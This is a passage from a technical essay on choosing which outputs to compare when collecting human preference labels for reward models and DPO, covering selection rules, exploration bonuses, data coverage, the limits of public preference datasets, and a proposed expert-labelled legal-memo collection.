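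Comparing answers across prompts can cover directions that comparisons within a prompt miss. Suppose the answers to one question score (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and the answers to another score (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2), where the second number is polish. Within each question, the answers differ only along (1,1). Across questions, we can compare (2,2) with (2,1), whose scores differ only in polish. But if people tend to favor answers to the first question for another reason, perhaps because the question is more interesting, the comparison measures that preference as well as the value of polish. More comparisons between these two sets of answers would not separate the two effects.

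The simulated judge in Shen and colleagues' experiment could compare any two answers by subtracting their scores. A person may find it much harder to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. The gains from cross-prompt pairs therefore depend on an ability that people may not have.

Lin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human choices to label summaries of Reddit posts and answers to questions. In each round, they generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 50 of the 3,000 pairs. They tested three language models with two to seven billion parameters. Policies trained on pairs chosen by their rule received higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier methods. Because the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment shows that the rule helps policies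 learn that model's preferences efficiently, but not that people would prefer the answers.

One of the earlier methods, which selects partly for large predicted gaps, did worse than random selection on Llama-2. It did well in the first round, when many of its confident predictions were wrong, but poorly once most were right and the labels only confirmed them. Lin and colleagues also note that the selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data.

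### An objection to general-purpose criteria

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the D and G criteria ignore something important about comparisons. Both reduce the width of the plausible range for each reward gap but take no account of where the range lies. If a gap is plausibly between 2 and 6, the developer already knows which output is better. A narrower range, from −0.5 to 1, leaves the winner in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore select the pair with the largest

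half-width of the plausible range − |estimated reward gap|

which is positive only when the range includes zero. The rule combines the attention to uncertainty of D-optimal selection with entropy sampling's preference for near-ties.

They prove that the saving can be large. Suppose each of d pairs measures a separate weight, and every reward gap is 1 except one, which is a small ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rule that always selects the widest range needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², because it keeps measuring every pair until it settles the hardest one. Their rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε at 0.1, the two expressions equal 1,000 and 110.

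Unlike the other studies here, their main experiment tested selection on human labels, which came from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was a weighted sum of fixed features from a small language model, and it received labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on pairs chosen by Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved more slowly, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Each reward model also chose the best of eight new answers. Two other reward models gave higher scores to the answers chosen with Zhao and Jun's rule, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

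The objection is sound if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair in the pool, but the target contrast may require more precision. In the two-feature example, the hardest pair in the pool to predict is (1,1) with (1,0), because the two outputs differ only in polish. Predicting its winner requires knowing the weight difference to within 0.5. Predicting whether (4,1) beats (3,3) requires knowing it to within 0.33, which takes 2.25 times as much information. A developer who stopped when every pair in the pool had a clear winner would therefore stop too soon. The developer can avoid this by adding the target pair to the list of pairs to predict, even though nobody can label it yet, as in the transductive bandit problem described earlier.

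### Looking for large quality gaps

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on a larger scale. They collected answers from 30 language models to the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Each rule chose two answers to each prompt, and a language model, not a person, judged which was better. The researchers then trained an 8B model with DPO on each resulting dataset and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvements in percentage points over the 8B model before training. The first column is the average of four tests, on school math, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the second is RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

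| How the pairs were chosen | Improvement after DPO | Improvement of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Judge all 30 answers, pair the best with the worst | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always prefer Qwen's 32B model to its 0.6B model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DeltaUCB used only two judged answers per prompt and did about as well as judging all 30 and pairing the best with the worst. A randomized version did similarly. With either version, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better results after DPO than 60,000 comparisons chosen at random or by the older dueling-bandit rules. On this basis, the researchers claim to match earlier results with as little as one sixth of the labels.

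The claim applies to DPO. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results of the full dataset built without active selection, about a third fewer than that dataset contains. Random selection also did much better relative to the other methods for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take to mean that diverse pairs matter more for reward models than large gaps do. More than half of DeltaUCB's average gain after DPO came from the chat test.

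These results seem to conflict with the two-feature example, in which DeltaUCB's choice gave almost no useful information. This may be because the example assumes accurate judges and a single unknown that matters. When a judge compares two answers of similar quality, its choice may depend mostly on its biases, and a wide gap in quality makes the label more reliable. RewardBench 2 also tests many contrasts at once, and a reward model may learn about most of them from pairs with large gaps. Neither explanation implies that DeltaUCB would choose pairs that help a reward model learn one particular contrast between excellent outputs.

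### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection when the policy being trained supplied all the candidates. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. Lee and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters, using reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges.

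With GPT-5 as judge, a 7B model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one trained on actively selected pairs. On prompts about harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as judge, a 1.7B model had a win rate of 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with actively selected ones. Active selection did better in some other settings, but often in those where the results of random selection varied greatly between runs. It also took 181 seconds per cycle, about 20 times as long as random selection.

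Neither random nor selected pairs consistently preserved a model's scores on general tests. In one setting, a 2B model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points because some runs failed badly, while the same model trained on selected pairs lost nothing. In another setting, selected pairs led to an average loss of 9.4 points and random pairs to a small gain. With only three runs of each kind, it is hard to tell which approach is more stable.

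Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, and it resembles the one that did worse than random on Llama-2 in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The results from Oh and colleagues are therefore evidence against that rule more than against adaptive selection in general. Adaptive selection may also help more when the candidates vary widely in quality and kind, as answers from 30 models do, than when they come from one policy and tend to be alike. If every pair in the pool is about as informative as the next, no rule can gain much by choosing among them. A developer could check this before paying for labels by calculating how much the predicted information about the target contrast varies across the pool.

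### Producing candidates of a new kind

No selection rule can help if an output like (4,1) never enters the pool. Finding new kinds of output requires exploration, which means changing what the policy generates.

One approach is to train generators to produce outputs that make informative comparisons. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) did this for text-to-image generation in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. They trained four policies together to write prompts for the image generator, so that a person's choice among the four resulting images would reveal as much as possible about their taste. The first design treats all four images as equally likely to be chosen, and an adaptive version updates those probabilities after each batch.

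In tests with ten styles, such as watercolor and film noir, GPT-4.1-mini made the choices in place of a person. The learned reward predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's held-out choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and needed fewer labels than random exploration to remain accurate. This method can show people combinations that the original generator would rarely produce, but it assumes the reward is linear in known features.

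A second approach adds an exploration bonus to the policy's training objective:

objective = average reward + α × average uncertainty − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus applies the principle of optimism, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as acting as if the environment were better than currently estimated, within the limits of statistical uncertainty. Either the optimism is justified and the policy has found something good, or people's labels reduce the uncertainty and the bonus shrinks.

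*AERO* (2026) compares its method with examples of the main alternatives. A passive method samples pairs from the current policy. Posterior sampling draws a plausible reward model at random and generates outputs that would be good if that model were right. A count-based bonus favors outputs unlike those the system has already tried, using a network to estimate how familiar each one is.

In the two-feature example, suppose the reference policy produces (4,1) and (1,4) each 1% of the time and one of the demonstrations the rest of the time. The true and rival weights are equally likely, so both unfamiliar outputs have an average reward of 3.125, below the best demonstration's 3.75. If the developer trains on the average reward with β = 0.1, the policy produces (4,1) about 0.006% of the time. People would almost never see it, so the developer would not discover the mistake.

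The two sets of weights give (4,1) rewards of 4.25 and 2, a standard deviation of 1.125. A bonus of one standard deviation raises its score to 4.25. The same is true of (1,4), while the demonstrations get no bonus because both sets of weights agree on them. The policy then produces each of the two unfamiliar outputs about 45% of the time. One is better than every demonstration and the other is worse than (2,2), but comparing them is very informative because one has three more units of correctness and the other has three more units of polish.

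Like any reward, the bonus can't elicit outputs that the reference policy never produces. It can also direct the policy toward nonsense, because the reward model is uncertain about nonsense too. People can easily reject nonsensical outputs, but each rejection uses a label.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that exploration can save many labels. Their system at Google DeepMind updates the reward model and the policy as choices arrive, and uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers expect a 1,000-fold saving with a million labels. The system also differed from the conventional method in several other ways, including a small positive addition to every training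 signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

### Two rounds of the example

After exploration, the developer can compare the new output directly. Suppose that in the first round people label 50 comparisons of (4,1) with (1,4) and 50 of (4,1) with (3,3), and they prefer (4,1) about 90% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second. Combined with the earlier demonstration labels, these choices give an estimate of about 0.5 for the target contrast, with a standard error of 0.19.

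If the reward is linear, a comparison with the poor output (1,4) gives about 1.5 times as much information about the target contrast as a direct comparison with the best demonstration. The direct comparisons don't rely on linearity, so the developer can use them to check the estimate from the pair that includes (1,4).

The output (4,1), with a reward of 4.25, is now the standard to beat. The developer retrains the policy on the updated reward model, and the policy begins to produce (5,0), which is even more correct but has no polish. The new target contrast is the reward of (5,0) minus that of (4,1). Its feature difference is (1,−1), the same as the weak pair's, so the developer can already estimate the contrast. The linear reward model predicts a gap of 0.75 (standard error 0.12) and a 68% chance that people will prefer (5,0).

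But suppose that correctness above 4 adds nothing that people value. The output (5,0) then has a true reward of 4, and people prefer it to (4,1) only 44% of the time. The earlier comparisons could not have shown this, because none included an output with correctness above 4. An ensemble of linear reward models would not reveal it either, since nearly every model consistent with the data would rank (5,0) first. About 17 direct comparisons of the two outputs would typically be enough to put the observed gap 1.96 standard errors from the predicted gap.

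The best selection rule has also changed. MaxMinLCB was useless at the start, when it compared the two best demonstrations, but it would now choose the right pair: (5,0), which the reward model ranks first, and its closest rival, (4,1). Ensemble disagreement would instead favor comparing (5,0) with the old standard, (3,3). That would also reveal the mistake, but the developer would have to infer how (5,0) compares with (4,1).

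A developer could therefore use part of each batch for pairs that inform the next target contrast, and the rest to compare the highest-scoring new outputs directly with the current standard. Here, the direct comparisons show that (4,1) should remain the standard. The developer can then refit the reward model so that the value of correctness levels off, and look for a different kind of improvement, such as an output that keeps correctness at 4 and adds polish.

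## What present preference datasets leave out

Choosing pairs adaptively requires people who can label new outputs as training goes on. Many developers instead train on a public dataset that someone else collected once. A reward model trained on such a dataset can learn to recognize better outputs only from the comparisons in it, and most of these are between ordinary chat answers from older models.

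### Why fixed data needs more coverage

Coverage is the degree to which the compared outputs include the kinds of output the trained system will produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it exactly for the case where the reference policy writes the compared outputs. Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C

for every output y and every policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on any single output, the reference policy must produce every output with a probability of at least 1/C. In the two-feature example, the reference policy produces the new output (4,1) 1% of the time, so C is at least 100. If it never produced (4,1), no constant would work.

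Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly without global coverage, whereas reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, as long as the learned rewards stay within fixed limits.

DPO fails because its loss depends only on the outputs in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy produces two equally good outputs half the time each and never produces a third. The DPO loss is the same for a policy that keeps this split and one that produces the first two outputs 5% of the time each and the third 90% of the time. The problem remains even if DPO learns almost the right implicit reward for each compared output. With β at 0.1, implicit rewards that are 0.1 too low for the first two outputs leave 63% of the probability for the third. Reinforcement learning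 avoids this because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

Song and colleagues therefore added to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled outputs. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8B model and GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate rose from 44.4% with ordinary DPO to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49.

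In this form of reinforcement learning, however, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores the new outputs, so the process provides no new information about what people prefer. The guarantee is also weak when good outputs are rare. It limits the policy's shortfall to roughly C times the typical error of the learned reward on the reference policy's outputs. If C is 100, a typical error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of about 1, twice the target contrast in the example. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can also be very large under local coverage.

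The first batch needs less coverage if a developer collects fresh labels as the policy changes. In the example, about 20 of 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy include (4,1). Suppose the developer instead labels four batches of 250 pairs, retrains the policy after each batch with β at 1, and uses the latest policy as the next reference. If the reward model has the true weights, the share of outputs that are (4,1) rises from 1% in the first batch to 3.5%, 7.0% and then 11.7%, and about 111 of the 1,000 pairs include it. With the rival weights, its share would fall, so fresh labels help only if the reward model or an exploration bonus favors the new output early on.

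### Good outputs that appear in no comparison

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO cannot promote an excellent output that is missing from the data. They state as a theorem that a training step does not change the probability of an output that appears in no comparison. But their proof assumes that training can adjust each output's probability separately. In a language model, the same parameters determine the probability of every output, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of outputs outside that pair.

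Suppose the policy's implicit reward in the two-feature example is a weighted sum of correctness and polish, and people compare the demonstrations with one another and also compare (1,0) with (0,1). These last two outputs are weak and so rare that they hardly affect the totals. With enough labels and β at 0.1, DPO raises the probability of (4,1) from 1% to 82%. If people compare only the demonstrations, gradient descent gives both features a weight of 0.625 and the probability of (4,1) falls to 0.006%. Neither dataset includes (4,1), but only the first has a comparison that measures the trade-off between the features.

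Song and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 outputs and 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the outputs, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best output. In a second simulation, where the outputs shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the uncompared outputs regardless of their quality. Shared features can therefore steer probability toward good outputs missing from the data. A real language model certainly shares features between outputs, but nobody can be sure they are the right ones.

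Pan and colleagues also experimented with the 8B Tülu model that Geng and colleagues had used. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt into quality levels, then trained the 8B model with DPO on pairs of answers from different levels. For prompts from UltraFeedback, the table gives win rates on a chat test that corrects for length.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
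|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Better preferred answers helped much more than worse rejected ones. In a further test, widening the quality gap with the same preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better preferred answers with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Even the pairs of low and worst answers doubled the model's original win rate, so training without the best answers can still bring a large improvement. This doesn't prove that the model learned from answers below its level, because some of the "low" answers may have been better than its own.

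Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce answers much better than the preferred ones in its data. Their own formula gives some reason to doubt this. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, DPO multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by

(frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

and rescales the results. When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the trained policy simply reproduces the preferred answers. When β is 0.1, an output that is 1.5 times as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones gets a factor of 58. Training then exaggerates the difference between the two groups, which can take the policy past the preferred answers, for better or worse.

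If developers replace only the rejected answers with new outputs, training has the same limits as imitation. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO approximately imitates the preferred answers when those answers stay fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy, and β is small. In their UltraFeedback experiment, the two methods had win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. To get past the limits of imitation, developers have to let new outputs win comparisons.

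### Who wrote and judged the outputs

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines five public datasets, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the preference data for Tülu 3. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studies the PRISM dataset and releases a new one, Community Alignment. The table compares these with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, often called HH.

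| Dataset | Year | Who wrote the outputs | Who chose | How compared outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 2022 | Anthropic's early models | People | Two replies from similar models |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4, by scoring each answer | In quality and style, as the models do |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Mostly Nvidia's models, and some people | People, by rating each answer | Often very little |
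| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Many open and commercial models | Models, including GPT-4o | Varies with the source |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 2024 | Synthetic code | Fixed in advance | One version has bugs added |
| PRISM | 2024 | 21 models | People | In wording more than in values |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | Models prompted for varied answers | People in five countries | In values, by design |

These datasets are large. HH has about 160,800 comparisons, Community Alignment has 233,319, and Tülu 3 has nearly 273,000, although many of Tülu 3's pairs come from UltraFeedback. In every comparison, both outputs answer the same prompt, which is harmless for training a policy.

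The age of the outputs is a more serious limitation. The best answers in UltraFeedback come from the GPT-4 of 2023, which is far behind current models, though researchers were still building experiments on its prompts in 2026. If a current model already writes better answers than both in a pair, the comparison can teach it only through features that still matter in answers as good as its own. Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report testing the outputs against expert human work, so these datasets give no evidence that any output is better than an expert's.

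Preference datasets also record little about each comparison. The Tülu 3 data combines more than seven earlier collections but doesn't include the quality or task type of each pair, so Djuhera and colleagues had to use other models to reconstruct that information. Many datasets record only which answer won, not by how much. Leading companies mostly keep their preference data secret, so some of what is missing from public datasets may exist in private ones.

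Some features vary together, as correctness and polish do in the demonstrations of the two-feature example. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the preferred program works and has comments explaining it, while the rejected one has bugs that no comment points out. Djuhera and colleagues also found pairs in which both programs do the same thing and the preferred one just has more comments. A reward model could predict many of these choices by rewarding comments alone. To separate correctness from commenting, the dataset would need working programs without comments and faulty ones with clear explanatory comments.

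HelpSteer2 has a similar problem if a developer carelessly turns its ratings into pairs. People rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Djuhera and colleagues formed pairs from the average of these ratings, so one extra point for verbosity counted as much as one for correctness.

### Wrong labels and near-ties

Djuhera and colleagues used a separate reward model to check the labels in Tülu 3, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a smaller mixture called ORPO. The model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded choices, and a second reward model gave similar results. In HelpSteer2, the two answers in a pair usually received nearly the same reward score. UltraFeedback's own scores are sometimes tied, which makes the choice of winner arbitrary.

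The 20% to 30% disagreement can't be read as an error rate, because the first reward model was trained partly on HH and UltraFeedback and may share their biases, and because people disagree with one another about as often. Training without the disputed labels gives better evidence that some labels do harm. The researchers kept pairs with good prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking, and adjusted the mix of tasks. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, but training on it instead raised the average score on 14 tests from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model.

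They also tried filtering HelpSteer3, a newer human-labeled dataset. Keeping only pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label raised the average score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, while keeping only pairs with large score gaps lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7, respectively.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did almost the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They counted negative gaps as the smallest, so they selected pairs that their model ranked opposite to the label first. Training on that tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. The two studies measured the gaps with different models and mostly used different datasets, so they don't directly contradict each other. But together they suggest that a mismatch between a reward model's ranking and a label is a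 poor guide to whether the label is wrong.

Filtering is especially risky for a developer who wants to go beyond the demonstrations. In the two-feature example, suppose a person correctly prefers (4,1) to the best demonstration, (3,3). A reward model with the rival weights would assign this choice a probability of only 15% and mark it as a likely error. The filter would remove the comparisons that could correct the reward model. Asking a few more people about the disputed pairs would cost more, but it could separate mistakes from new information.

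### Prompts and candidates that limit the comparison

A vague prompt limits how good the compared answers can be. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and had an 8B model answer each one several times. Good prompts led to higher scores for both the best and the worst answers. They then had GPT-4o revise the weak prompts in a larger sample of 32,000 and generated new pairs of answers. DPO with the revised prompts gave the 8B model a length-corrected win rate of 18.8% on a chat test, compared with 11.9% with the original prompts. A 7B model improved much less, from 13.0% to 14.6%. In a human evaluation, 88% of the revised prompts kept the original task. Even with clearer prompts, the answers are still limited by the ability of the model that generates them.

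Candidates can also be too alike in ways that matter to people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. These values differed along two dimensions: reason and social change versus religion and tradition, and individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers favored reason and autonomy, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

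Suppose a grieving person asks a chatbot for support. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, no number of labels can show how much people value religious content.

Sampling more answers from the same model did little to solve this. When a model generated four answers separately, on average 15% of the sets included one with traditional values and 30% included one that stressed security. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, because it varies the words more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

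The difference carried over to training. DPO and three other methods struggled to learn preferences for these values from the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models. All four did much better with sets of answers that one model had written together. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the values in each answer, with 80% to 91% accuracy on labeled examples. The improvement is still large, and it shows that using more models doesn't guarantee variety.

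Community Alignment uses this sampling method. It includes more than 2,500 sets of answers each labeled by at least ten people, and 44% of the choices come with a written explanation. With this data, researchers can separate random disagreement from real differences in taste. However, the answers vary in values, not in quality. A developer who wants to know how experts trade correctness against polish would have to ask for answers that vary in those respects.

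### Few expert judgments and few long tasks

The largest gap is in demanding work, such as reports or projects that would take a person hours. People find these outputs hardest to judge, so a reward model needs the most help with them. The datasets consist instead of chat answers and short programs. Djuhera and colleagues classified about half of the prompts in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 as requests for information. Planning, editing and brainstorming each made up only 2% to 6% of the datasets they classified.

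Expert comparisons exist, but mostly in small studies. *JudgmentBench*, for instance, tested whether lawyers recognize intended differences in quality, but not whether a model's best work surpasses their own. Filtering the existing chat datasets can't fill this gap because it can only remove comparisons, so someone has to collect new ones.

### A collection of 900 outputs and 3,600 labels

A modest collection could start with 100 tasks from one field, such as legal memos that take an expert about two hours to write. Two experts each write an answer to every task, and other experts choose the better one as the demonstration. An editor then makes two altered versions of it, one with a substantive error that reads just as well and one that is equally correct but badly written. A current leading model also writes three answers together, with instructions to vary correctness and polish separately.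 All the answers to a task should be of similar length.

Three experts who wrote none of the answers label each pair, without knowing who wrote what.

| Comparisons for each task | Pairs | Labels for 100 tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two expert answers | 1 | 300 | Choose the demonstration |
| The demonstration with each altered version | 2 | 600 | Measure correctness and polish separately |
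| The two altered versions | 1 | 300 | Measure the trade-off between them |
| The three model answers with one another | 3 | 900 | Measure the trade-off in strong answers |
| Each model answer with the demonstration | 3 | 900 | Test the reward model |
| Two later answers with the current standard | 2 | 600 | Check new outputs after training |

The developer fits a reward model to the 2,100 labels in the first four rows and uses it to predict the 900 in the fifth. The training comparisons deliberately never pair the expert's work with the model's on the same task, so the reward model can relate the two only through features they share. The test therefore shows whether the reward model can score a model's answer against the best demonstration without training on such comparisons. The developer could run the same test on a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback to see how much the new data adds.

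If the reward model agrees with the majority of experts on 65% of the 300 test pairs, the standard error is about 2.8 points if the pairs are independent, and up to 4.8 points if the model tends to get all three pairs for a task right or all three wrong. Either error is small enough to distinguish 65% from guessing. The developer should report the result separately for the pairs in which experts preferred the model's answer, because a reward model that always favored the demonstration could otherwise look accurate.

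After the test, the developer adds the 900 labels to the training data, retrains the policy and has it write two new answers to each task. Experts compare these with the earlier answer they liked best. This brings the collection to 900 outputs and 3,600 labels, less than 2% of the number in Community Alignment. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, judging takes 1,200 hours and writing the expert answers takes another 400, roughly a year's work for one person. The dataset should record who wrote each answer, who judged it, how long the judgment took and whether the judge considered the answers tied.

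Experts may notice a quality of AI writing unrelated to correctness or polish. Because this quality would differ only between the two pieces of the graph, the training comparisons would not show how much it affects experts' preferences. Having a model make half of the alterations and people make the other half would bring some of this difference into the training data. The test also needs enough answers that are better than the demonstration. If experts preferred a model's answer in only ten of the 100 tasks, the developer would need a stronger model or a different field before drawing conclusions about better outputs.
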